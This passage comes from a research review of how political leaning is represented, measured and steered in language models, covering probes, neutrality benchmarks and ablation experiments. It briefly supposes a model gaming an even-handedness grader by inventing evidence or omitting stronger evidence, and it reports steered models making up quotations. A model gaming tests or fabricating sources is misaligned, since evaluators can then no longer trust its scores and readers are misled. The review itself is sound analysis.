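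At layer 18, a probe trained on the autoencoder's features had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for one trained on the raw activation. By the last layer, both were at about 0.94. Tam concludes that partisanship is spread over many directions in the middle of the model and concentrated in fewer features later on. Another explanation is that the autoencoder drops whatever matters least for reconstructing the activation, which at layer 18 may include some of the information about party.

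Of the ten features with the largest weights in the layer-18 probe, five each responded almost exclusively to tweets from one party. One responded to attacks on the administration over the IRS, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the 30 tweets that activated it most were all from Republicans. Another responded to tweets about voting rights and democracy, and its top 30 were all from Democrats. The remaining five features were harder to interpret. One of them responded to angry rhetoric from both parties, with 16 of its top 30 tweets from one party and 14 from the other.

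These features suggest that the probe's direction blends several topics that one party talks about more than the other. A Republican's tweet about voting rights may well activate a feature that the probe counts as Democratic. Deleting the direction would therefore also remove some information about a tweet's topic.

But the list doesn't show how many political directions there are, because an autoencoder with 32,768 features can split one broad direction into many narrower ones. The angles between the features' vectors would be more informative than the party counts. A single axis could describe the vectors for the IRS and for voting rights if they pointed in nearly opposite directions, but not if they were at right angles.

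### One axis or several

Two directions can be quite far apart and still give similar rankings, so the transfer from politicians to news outlets could have succeeded without a single axis. Suppose activations vary equally in every direction, so that projections onto two directions correlate at the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose also that a separate direction gives the outlets' slant perfectly. If the politicians' direction correlates at 0.8 with outlet slant, the two directions are 37 degrees apart. Deleting the politicians' direction then leaves another that still correlates at 0.6 with outlet slant. If the outlet ratings contain errors, the true angle is smaller, but the transfer alone can't show that it is zero.

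Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that "left" and "right" each combine several ideas. They mention France's National Front (now the National Rally), which people usually call far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. They divide politics into four dimensions, following an online quiz called 8values.

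| Dimension | Left | Right | Topics include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | equality | market | jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | globe | nation | immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | liberty | authority | voting rights, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | progress | tradition | religion, education, LGBTQ issues |

Hu and colleagues collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage across the political spectrum. They had GPT-4o write left-leaning and right-leaning statements about each event, based on the concepts in the table. They then ran the roughly 10,000 statements through eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

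The scheme classifies liberty as left-wing on every civil topic, including guns, where the American left generally wants more restrictions. It therefore counts a statement defending gun rights as left-wing, though most Americans might call it conservative.

At their best layers, linear probes classified statements within each dimension with an average accuracy of 92–96%, depending on the model. Classifying statements by their projection onto the difference between the left and right averages was less consistent. This method was 92% accurate in Llama 3 8B, compared with 96% for the probe, but 75% accurate in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 93%. The task was the same in both models, so the size of this gap doesn't reliably indicate the number of political dimensions. The comparison also favours the probe, which could learn its own threshold, while the other method used only the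 sign of the projection.

Hu and colleagues compared the directions for different political dimensions in Llama 3 8B to see whether the dimensions were separate. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, which they count as left, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, which they count as right. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. They call the early overlap a "concept confound" and conclude that the later layers separate the two concepts.

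The figure for layer 8 is hard to interpret. It comes from the least accurate of the three methods, which finds the direction of greatest variation among the pairs of statements, whether or not that variation is political. Early layers also distinguish little between left and right. The two directions may have been similar because both picked up something like sentence length. The figure for layer 28 matters more for erasure. Directions with a similarity of −0.17 are almost at right angles, so deleting one would leave the other nearly intact.

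Hu and colleagues also trained a single left–right probe on all four dimensions together. It was reasonably accurate on held-out statements from their own dataset but less accurate on statements from the 8values quiz and an AllSides survey, while the separate probes stayed accurate. This suggests that a single axis depends partly on the mix of topics in its training data. But they report that the separate probes also did well on the whole set of new statements, not just those from their own dimension. If a probe trained on economic statements works on statements about religion, the dimensions must have something in common.

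Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested whether the direction that Kim and colleagues found using politicians also affects other political tasks. Steering three models along this direction changed how they judged the slant of political statements, but had weak or inconsistent effects on which presidential candidate they chose when asked to answer as a liberal or a conservative. Zhang infers that the models represent ideology in several partly separate ways.

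The voting task is weak evidence that votes have a direction of their own, because pushing the model along a direction can fail to change its answer for other reasons. In a master's thesis, Zhang (2026) suggests two. An instruction to answer as a liberal may determine the vote so strongly that the push makes no difference, and alignment training may have made one candidate the safer answer. Researchers could test for a separate direction by training a probe to predict the simulated vote and measuring the angle between its direction and the one for voting records.

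The most surprising evidence for a shared axis, also from the thesis, comes from images. Zhang trained probes on politicians' names in Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images, and applied them to pictures. For 550 official portraits of members of Congress, the average probe score correlated at 0.54 with the member's DW-NOMINATE score. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, the correlation was 0.58 after averaging the scores for each member's images. Zhang concludes that identity, party and ideology lie at least partly along one direction, in pictures as well as text.

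The model may have recognised some of the faces, as Zhang acknowledges. Democrats in that Congress also included many more women and more Black and Hispanic members than Republicans did, so a direction that partly tracks sex or race would produce some correlation. Deleting that direction could then unintentionally affect how the model represents women or Black people.

### Other countries and other languages

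The American direction predicts party positions well in some countries and badly in others. Kim and colleagues applied their Llama 2 probes to 411 parties around the world and compared the results with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project, a database of party programmes. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia, 0.883 in Canada and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. Most countries have only a handful of parties in the sample, so the figure for any one country is unreliable. But if the correlation is negative in a country, pushing the model to the American left would move it to the right by that country's standards.

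Training probes on European politicians did not raise their scores to the level reached for US politicians. Nourji trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores that political scientists had computed from their votes. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.458 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.667 in Llama 3.1, compared with 0.833 to 0.881 for members of the US Congress in the same models.

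Age doesn't explain the difference, since the correlations for US politicians from the same period were between 0.798 and 0.874. Nourji suggests that the models' training data contained less English text about European politicians, and that the European left–right axis may not match the American one.

The same heads tended to be the most informative for both parliaments. When Nourji ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted ideology, the American and European rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. The two parliaments could still have different directions within the same head, because each head in Llama 2 produces a vector of 128 numbers, which has room for both. An edit to the American direction could therefore leave the European one in place.

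All these experiments used English prompts, so they can't show whether a direction found in English also works in Polish or Hindi. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. The study gave political questionnaires to eight open models in 14 languages and found that language was one of the largest influences on the models' apparent political positions, especially on economic questions. It measured answers rather than activations, but a developer who removed a direction found in English would still need to test the model in other languages.

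### Who is speaking and which side the model favours

None of the labels in these experiments measures which side the model itself favours.

| Probe | What the model reads | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | a US politician's name | how that person votes |
| Nourji | the name of a member of the European Parliament | how that person votes |
| Tam | a tweet | the author's party |
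| Hu and colleagues | a statement by GPT-4o | the side GPT-4o was asked to take |

Tam prefers tweets to voting records because language models produce talk, and votes contain no information about how partisans talk. Voting records do distinguish moderates from hardliners in the same party, which party labels can't do. But the records cover only legislators and the questions they vote on. According to Zhang's thesis, they may miss populism and the more varied beliefs of ordinary people.

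A model needs to keep track of who is speaking even if it has no preference, because it has to predict different words for Elizabeth Warren than for Rand Paul. Kim and colleagues inadvertently give an example. They had the models write essays on political issues and applied the probes to each token. In Mistral's essay on abortion, which set out both sides' arguments, the probe's score was liberal where the essay described a woman's right to make decisions about her own body and conservative where it described abortion as the intentional ending of a human life. The score followed the side the model was presenting, so an essay that gives both sides equal space should produce large swings in both directions.

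Averaging the scores over whole essays doesn't give a reliable measure of the model's lean either. Over 90 essays per model, the averages were slightly conservative: 0.048 for Vicuna, 0.054 for Llama 2 and 0.143 for Mistral. But when the same models wrote statements beginning "I believe that", GPT-4o rated them as liberal on average, and its ratings of a sample agreed closely with those of a small, politically balanced group of people. The essays and statements may really have leaned in different directions. The probe's scale may also be off-centre for essays, since its zero point comes from politicians' voting records and an even-handed essay wouldn't necessarily score zero.

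## How the neutrality of a model's answers is measured

Probes don't show which side a model favours, so any claim that an edited model gives neutral answers depends on a test of what the model writes. The main tests measure different things.

### Four tests of the same model

Questionnaires are the simplest kind of test. The best-known one, the Political Compass, is an online quiz that asks how strongly a person agrees or disagrees with statements, then places them on an economic axis and a social one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement was that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. The table shows how each kind of test might handle this issue. Only the first item comes from a real test.

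| Test | Example | Neutral result |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Do you agree that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week? | No consistent agreement or disagreement |
| Open-ended writing | Write a news article about free childcare. | An article that favours neither side |
| Paired prompts | Write a persuasive essay for free childcare. Write one against it. | Two equally good essays |
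| Ratings by people of different parties | Does this answer about free childcare fairly include your view? | High approval, equal across parties |

A model's answer to a questionnaire can change with the wording. To allow for this, Ceron and colleagues used six versions of each statement, including a negation and a version with the opposite meaning, and combined them with 12 instructions. They sampled each of the 72 resulting prompts 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. Their score runs from −1 to 1, and a score near either end means the model takes the same side almost every time. A score of 0 is harder to interpret, because a model that picks a side at random also gets 0.

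Users also rarely ask a chatbot to choose for them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% were about elections or voting, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Forced choices are more realistic for judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding on these.

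The questionnaire and the paired prompts can give opposite results for the same model. A model that agrees with free childcare every time but writes an equally strong essay for either side would fail the questionnaire and pass the paired prompts. A model that declines to agree or disagree, but then writes a detailed essay in favour and a few bullet points against, would pass only the questionnaire.

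Open-ended writing is closer to ordinary use, but someone has to judge whether the text is neutral. An article about a policy could give supporters and opponents five sentences each, yet open with a struggling mother and not mention the cost until the last line. Readers may well disagree about whether that article is slanted.

Paired prompts avoid this problem by comparing two answers with each other instead of with an ideal middle. But each user sees only one answer. A model can treat both sides equally by enthusiastically agreeing with everybody or by refusing both requests. Neutral questions, such as what free childcare would do, have no opposite, so a model could also pass while leaning to one side whenever it answers them.

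Stray's definition relies on ratings by people of different parties. An answer does well if, for example, 80% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans say that it fairly includes their view. If only 20% of each say so, approval is equal but both sides feel misrepresented. The model that refuses both essays would probably get this result. Ratings can miss errors that both parties like, and they leave out anyone whose view neither party holds.

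### Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A language model grades each pair by comparing the two answers' depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

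The grader also records whether each answer acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, but only in 46% of its answers, even though it treated the two sides alike in 95% of pairs. This isn't necessarily a fault, because many of the prompts ask for one-sided writing.

Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds before a conversation), compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

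The latest even-handedness score is 99%, which Anthropic gave in October for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The article is from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, so it is weaker evidence than the system cards. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the 99% result. In its own test, which used a grader from another company, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. That is too few pairs to confirm the 99% figure, since a model with a true rate of 94% would pass all 36 about one time in nine.

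A high average can also hide a large bias on one topic. If the 1,350 pairs are spread evenly, each topic has nine, and a model that was completely one-sided on immigration but fair on everything else would still score 99.3%. Mythos 5.1's 98.3% corresponds to about 23 failed pairs, which could be scattered across the test or come from three topics. Anthropic acknowledges that the test counts every topic equally, regardless of how contested each one is. The test also covers mainly US politics and only the first reply in a conversation.

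OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal prompt, the user calls border enforcement racist and says that children are dying, while in the charged conservative one, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't at the border.

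GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and worse on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts having a larger effect than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score 0.

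A model that agrees with every user would pass Anthropic's even-handedness measure but fail OpenAI's test, which penalises amplifying the user's slant. This may partly explain why GPT-5 came fifth of six in Anthropic's comparison but did well in OpenAI's. The two results are compatible anyway, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own older models. Anthropic also tested Claude with a system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and says that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

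OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias, but that total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If 5.75% of the responses were political, the same share as among US Claude conversations, the estimate would mean that fewer than one in 575 political responses shows bias. That rate is still low, though it relies on the same AI grader.

### How much the grader matters

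Both companies use AI graders because people are slow, expensive and less consistent. When Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 grade the same pairs for even-handedness, they agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed 85% of the time. But two models trained on similar text could agree because they share a political lean, so agreement doesn't show that the grades are right.

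Graders can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An edit that damages a model could easily lead to answers like that, and this mistake could make the edit look successful.

The choice of judge can greatly change a neutrality score. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models judge articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. All four were given the same eight-part definition of neutrality, but DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. Yet all four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. A score such as "87% neutral" therefore means little without the name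 of the judge, but a comparison made by one judge can still be informative. Tests of an edited model should therefore use the same judge before and after the edit, and preferably a second judge as a check.

Anthropic says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. The most direct way to check this would be to ask people on each side, but neither company has published scores from people of different parties. An AI grader can only estimate how those people would answer.

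### The same request in sixteen languages

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested whether a model's idea of a neutral text stays in the same place when the language changes. They used 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, which makes 2,464 combinations. For each combination, they did the following:

1. They had the model write 10 passages in favour of a position, 10 against it and 10 neutral ones, about 74,000 passages in total. On climate change, for example, it wrote news articles and editorials supporting environmental policies, opposing them, or simply about them.
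2. They turned each passage into a vector with separate embedding models. These vectors represent the finished text and are not the writing model's own activations.
3. They trained a linear probe to separate the passages for and against.
4. They used the probe to score the neutral passages. The average score is the neutral point, which shows where the model's neutral writing falls between the two sides as the same model presents them.

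They then calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from each factor. Differences among the ten neutral passages within a combination, each with its own prompt, accounted for 88%. The other 12% was systematic, and of that part, 62% came from language-related terms, 26% from topic and 12% from model-related terms.

The language-related part consists almost entirely of interactions between language and topic, meaning that a language may shift the scores of neutral texts towards one side on democracy and towards the other on gender. If texts in some language score 0.5 too high on democracy and 0.5 too low on gender, subtracting 0.5 from every score fixes democracy but leaves gender 1 too low.

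In the study, consistent differences between languages made up 1.01% of the total variation in scores, and language–topic interactions made up 6.42%. Correcting each language's scores by the best possible constant would therefore remove only about a seventh of the language-related variation. Correcting all scores by the same constant would remove none of it, because the gaps between scores would stay the same.

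Steering resembles such a constant, since it adds the same vector to the activations whatever the topic or language. The comparison isn't exact, because the same vector can affect different texts by different amounts, and Amayuelas and colleagues did not edit any model. But their results suggest that a steering strength that works for English questions about taxes could make a model less neutral on other topics or in other languages.

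Switching to another model wouldn't solve the problem either. The average pattern of ten models across languages and topics predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. Part of this similarity may come from the prompts, because every model received the same translations. Swapping one word in a prompt for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. To explain the whole language effect, a poor translation would have to move the neutral point a good deal more than a synonym does.

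For single passages, the neutral point's correlation with human ratings was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between human raters. It was more reliable for averages over a topic. The neutral point measures consistency rather than fairness. If a model writes a weak case against immigration and a strong case for it, a text halfway between the two isn't necessarily balanced.

Amayuelas and colleagues also graded 12,318 pairs of passages, one arguing for a position and one against it, following Anthropic's test. The judge found 14.5% of pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60–75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In uneven pairs, the passage in favour was better 11.5 times as often as the passage against. On those three topics, the side in favour is roughly the American left's, but the topics also include military operations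 and security measures, where it is closer to the right's. Some of the imbalance may reflect a general tendency to argue for things more readily than against them.

Two other judges were more lenient, and the share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across the three. All three found problems with the same topics. The rubric also counted equal refusals as even-handed, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100%.

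OpenAI's early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions. This is compatible with the language study, because a model can show the same kinds of bias everywhere while favouring different sides in different languages. Together, these findings suggest that testing in English may be enough to draw up a list of biases to check for, but not to certify a model for use in Thai.

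### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues hold that developers can only approximate political neutrality. Ceron and colleagues don't go that far, but some of their points support the argument. They also count centrism as an ideology, and they note that a slight change is enough to turn a plain description of a country's tax system into a political text about its inefficiencies.

They also looked for political content in the training data of three families of open models. Left-leaning documents were between 1.7 and 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data and in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.88. This correlation makes it unlikely that these models had a neutral starting point that an edit could restore, though it doesn't prove that the data caused the answers. It also isn't obvious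 what balanced data would look like, since using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would also be a political choice.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat even-handedness as something a company can define, measure and improve, but neither claims to have reached perfect neutrality. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and OpenAI's own reference answers fall short of a perfect score. Both sides of this dispute therefore accept approximations in practice, and they differ more over how much a high score means. A score of 98% shows that a model treats the two sides in the test alike, but someone had to choose those sides and the topics. Fisher's objection applies to that choice, so a higher score can't resolve it.

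People use "neutral" for three different aims, which conflict when the parties dispute a fact. Suppose one party says that burglaries rose last year, the other says that they fell, and the police recorded a fall of 5%. A balanced answer gives both claims equal space. A noncommittal answer describes the disagreement without saying who is right. An accurate answer reports the fall, which helps the second party.

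Both companies want accuracy as well as balance. Anthropic asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so it can still be definite about settled facts. Both companies want models to withhold opinions on contested questions, but they count refusing to discuss politics as a fault. Vlahos and colleagues gave their judges a definition based on Wikipedia's policy, under which viewpoints should appear in proportion and fringe views should not be exaggerated. In a paired test, by contrast, a model does well if it gives both sides the same quality of help.

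This can penalise a model for being accurate. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of evidence in the two answers, so if the evidence is better on one side, two honest essays will differ. A model could then raise its score by inventing evidence for the weaker case or leaving some out of the stronger one. This may partly explain the low scores on climate change in the language study, since Amayuelas and colleagues did not grade whether the passages were correct.

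Editing a political direction could raise an even-handedness score in a similar way. If the edit removed information about which arguments each side makes, the model's essays for and against free childcare might become equally vague, and a grader that only compared the two essays could rate the model as more even-handed.

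## What happens when the political direction is removed or pushed

Tam tested removal on the instruction-following Llama 3.1 8B by setting the projection onto the partisan direction to zero at layer 18 while the model generated text. Layer 18 was a compromise between layer 14, where the direction had only just become stable, and the last layer, where no later layers would remain to process the edit. The 150 test prompts covered contested issues such as health care, taxes and affirmative action, and each could plausibly be completed in favour of either party. The table shortens five of the published examples. Its last two columns show what the model wrote when Tam instead pushed its activations along the same direction.

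| Prompt | Projection removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | set back patient care and doctors' autonomy | insure everyone, more fairly | be a nightmare for taxpayers |
| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | help low-paid workers, but raise costs and perhaps cost jobs | raise pay for about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year |
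| Repealing Obamacare would | cause a public health crisis | be "reckless" | raise costs for people who are already ill |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | a disaster for democracy | a "grave threat" to democracy | a power grab by Trump, though a larger court would be constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | the progressive wing of his party | the radical left |

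### Removal had uneven results

With the projection removed, the Sanders sentence reads like an encyclopedia entry, and the minimum wage sentence mentions both benefits and costs. But the Medicare sentence is conservative, and the Obamacare sentence is liberal. Tam also counts the Supreme Court sentence as left-leaning, which is odd because "packing" means adding seats to the court, and opposition to it comes mainly from Republicans.

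It's hard to tell how much of this the edit caused, because the examples don't include the unedited model's completions. The unedited model may well have also finished "Bernie Sanders represents" with "Vermont in the U.S. Senate", since that is an obvious completion. Tam read the completions and sorted them into patterns, but reports no scores from people or an AI grader, no comparison with removing a random direction, and no new probe trained on the edited activations. The experiment therefore can't show how much less partisan the answers became or how much information about party remained.

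Tam gives three possible explanations for the remaining lean, and more than one may be true:

- The lean may come from the model's weights as a whole and not from one direction. Progressive training text, or human raters who preferred progressive answers, could have caused this.
- Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and the edit removes only one.
- Later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from copies elsewhere or from nonlinear traces.

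The first explanation fits the Obamacare answer but not the Medicare answer, which leaned right.

A simpler problem is that Tam removed the probe's direction rather than the mean difference, so the edit doesn't achieve linear guardedness. If c is the cosine between the two directions, removing the probe's direction leaves the mean difference at √(1 − c²) of its original length. With a cosine of 0.5, 87% would remain. A new linear probe could then detect party at layer 18, before any later layer rebuilt the signal.

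Tam concludes that ablation weakens partisan content but does not guarantee neutrality. A few slanted answers after ablation are enough to support the claim about neutrality, but the claim that partisan content weakens needs a scored comparison with the unedited model.

### Pushing had stronger effects

Tam pushed the model by adding the partisan direction at 15–30% of the activation's length, which is probably much more than ablation removes. A 4,096-entry vector pointing in a random direction typically has a projection onto any fixed direction of 1/64 of its length, or about 1.6%. Real activations aren't random, so this is only a rough guide, but the difference in size may explain why pushing changed the answers more clearly than removal did.

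Pushing the model left and pushing it right led to opposite conclusions on Medicare for All and the minimum wage. The two pushes were equally large, so a general disturbance of the model can't easily explain the difference. On Obamacare, both pushes produced arguments against repeal, though the leftward version quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward version listed medical charities. On the Supreme Court, the leftward push produced opposition to adding seats and the rightward push produced a defence of the legality of adding them, which is the reverse of what one would expect from the two parties.

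The pushed model also produced made-up sources. Even at the lowest strength, a rightward push produced a false quotation from Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, about a tax increase of 20–30%. Tam found no real source for such statements, though the politicians exist and were usually on the side the model was pushed toward. Tam infers that the direction carries information about who speaks for which party. But the model also produced a made-up newspaper byline when the projection was removed, so some of these prompts may lead to made-up sources without any push.

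Pushing the model left or right also changed its answers to some questions that weren't about politics. Asked for the best places to move to in the US, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. Tam saw no effect on questions about cars and home energy. A constant push meant to correct the slant of political answers would therefore also change some everyday advice.

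### Steered essays

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of steering on 1,134 short essays. They added a multiple of each probe's weights to the outputs of 16 to 96 attention heads at every token the model wrote. The steering strength ranged from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna each wrote about nine issues, starting with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". GPT-4o then rated each essay's slant from 1 to 7.

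When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and rating was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures shows that strength accounted for about 37% of the variation in the ranking of Llama 2's essays and about 15% for each of the other two models. Steering therefore shifted ratings on average, but it gave only loose control over the rating of a single essay.

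In the scoring prompt that Kim and colleagues print, 7 means strongly liberal, but in their results, higher ratings mean more conservative. Their sample essays move in the intended direction, so they probably reversed the scale before the analysis.

Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and had smaller effects on free speech and trust in science. On gun control and climate change, the models wrote longer texts when steered left. Some essays contradicted themselves. At a strength of 20, Llama 2 wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of each model's texts were coherent.

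Kim and colleagues also steered different parts of Llama 2 separately. When they steered the first 21 layers, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the model's text was 0.540. When they steered the last 11, it was −0.022, even though probes on attention heads in those layers also predicted slant. A probe can therefore find political information in layers where editing it has no visible effect on what the model writes.

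The effect also appeared on topics the model could not have memorised opinions about. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 2 neutral facts about a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike, both from after its training data ended. Steering strength and slant still correlated at 0.479 and 0.470, although each figure comes from only 21 texts. The model supported the energy law whether it was steered left or right, but as reasons it cited disadvantaged communities when steered left and dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

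### Steered questionnaires in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B and measured the result with the Political Compass quiz. They trained a probe for each attention head on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, and chose the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) with the most accurate probes. To steer the model right, they added each chosen head's average conservative activation minus its average liberal activation, and to steer it left they subtracted this difference. They gave the model the quiz's 62 statements with 11 wordings of the instructions.

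At a strength of 25, the English answers moved in the intended direction under all 11 wordings. The same vectors, computed from English texts, also moved the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But in some languages the model stopped giving usable answers to many of the statements. The table shows the average number of unusable answers.

| Language | No push | Pushed towards conservative | Pushed towards liberal |
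|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |

After the liberal push in Turkish, the model gave usable answers to fewer than half of the 62 statements, so its new position on the compass is based on far fewer answers. A developer who tested only in English would have missed almost all of this damage.

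Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the results differ between languages because the model saw different amounts of training data in each. The size of the push may also matter. In their formula, a strength of 25 moves a head's projection by 25 standard deviations. For comparison, the two parties' tweets are about two standard deviations apart along Tam's direction. Later layers have probably never received activations so far from the normal range.

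### How steering changes judgements and rewriting

Pushing a model along the political direction also changes how it classifies other people's politics. Zhang had GPT-4o mini write 240 statements in the names of 40 members of Congress, then had three models classify each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Llama 2 classified most of the statements as conservative when Zhang pushed it to the left, and most as liberal when Zhang pushed it to the right.

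The direction of this effect depended on the model. Zhang repeated the test with five different numbers of heads. Qwen 2.5 behaved like Llama 2 in four of the five, while Llama 3.1 did the opposite in four of the five, calling more statements liberal when pushed left. Many of the correlations between strength and average label were above 0.8 in absolute value, but each comes from only seven averages. These correlations show that the shift was regular, but not how large it was.

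*Navigating the digital spectrum* similarly reports that prompting a model to take on a political role changed its decision boundary in sensitive classification tasks. Both results are reasons against using an edited model to evaluate its own neutrality.

In Zhang's simulated elections, pushing Llama 2 to the right unexpectedly made it more likely to choose Biden over Trump when the prompt told it to answer as a conservative. When told to answer as a liberal, all three models chose Biden almost every time, however they were pushed.

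In the test most relevant to neutrality, Zhang asked Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements without political bias, at strengths of −30, 0 and 30, and had GPT-5 label the results. The model did best with no push. At −30, it added a phrase about "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights in schools. At 30, its rewrite of the same statement was incoherent. Zhang also set out to test whether a weak push might improve neutrality, but the published results cover only these three strengths.

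In the later thesis, Zhang applied the same kind of push to an image-generating model. The push changed both the style of the pictures and the demographics of the people in them. The political direction evidently overlaps with features that a developer adjusting political slant would not want to change.

### An attempt to reduce slant by steering

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used steering specifically to make models less slanted. They worked with versions of DeepSeek and Mistral that have 7 billion parameters, and with prompts in English, Urdu and Punjabi. Their method has four steps:

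1. Turn statements from the Political Compass into pairs of prompts that take opposite positions.
2. At each of five layers, train a linear probe to separate the two sides, and scale its weights to length 1.
3. Average the five weight vectors, giving more weight to those that separate the sides better.
4. Add this average, called a steering vector ensemble, to the last token's activation at all five layers while the model writes.

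They mainly measured slant by counting words from fixed lists:

slant = (words from one side − words from the other) / (all listed words found)

For social issues, the progressive list includes "equality", "rights" and "diversity", and the conservative list includes "traditional", "moral" and "heritage". A reply scores 0 if it contains equally many words from both lists or none from either, so "Women should stay at home" would count as neutral. "I like traditional food" would count as completely conservative because "traditional" is the only listed word in it.

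By this measure, the ensemble reduced social slant by about 50% but economic slant by less than 5%. Steering with the vector from a single layer reduced economic slant by up to 30% but social slant by less than 5%. Part of the 50% reduction may come from replies that took the same position in different words. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that word lists can miss subtle bias.

The paper also reports scores for Urdu before and after steering. Mistral's economic score fell from 2.5 to 0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score rose from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2, slightly past the centre. These scores probably come from the separate stance classifier that the paper describes, because some fall outside the −1 to 1 range of word-list scores. If so, they are somewhat better evidence of a change in position than word-list scores, though they cover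 only one language.

The method worked best at a strength of 1.0, and stronger pushes reduced slant less. Quality fell on economic prompts in Punjabi. The quality score measures length, vocabulary variety and grammar, but not whether a reply answers the prompt, so it could miss other damage.

### Where the centre is and how hard to push

Someone can move a model to the left by choosing a direction and adding it, but moving the model to the centre also requires knowing how much of it to add.

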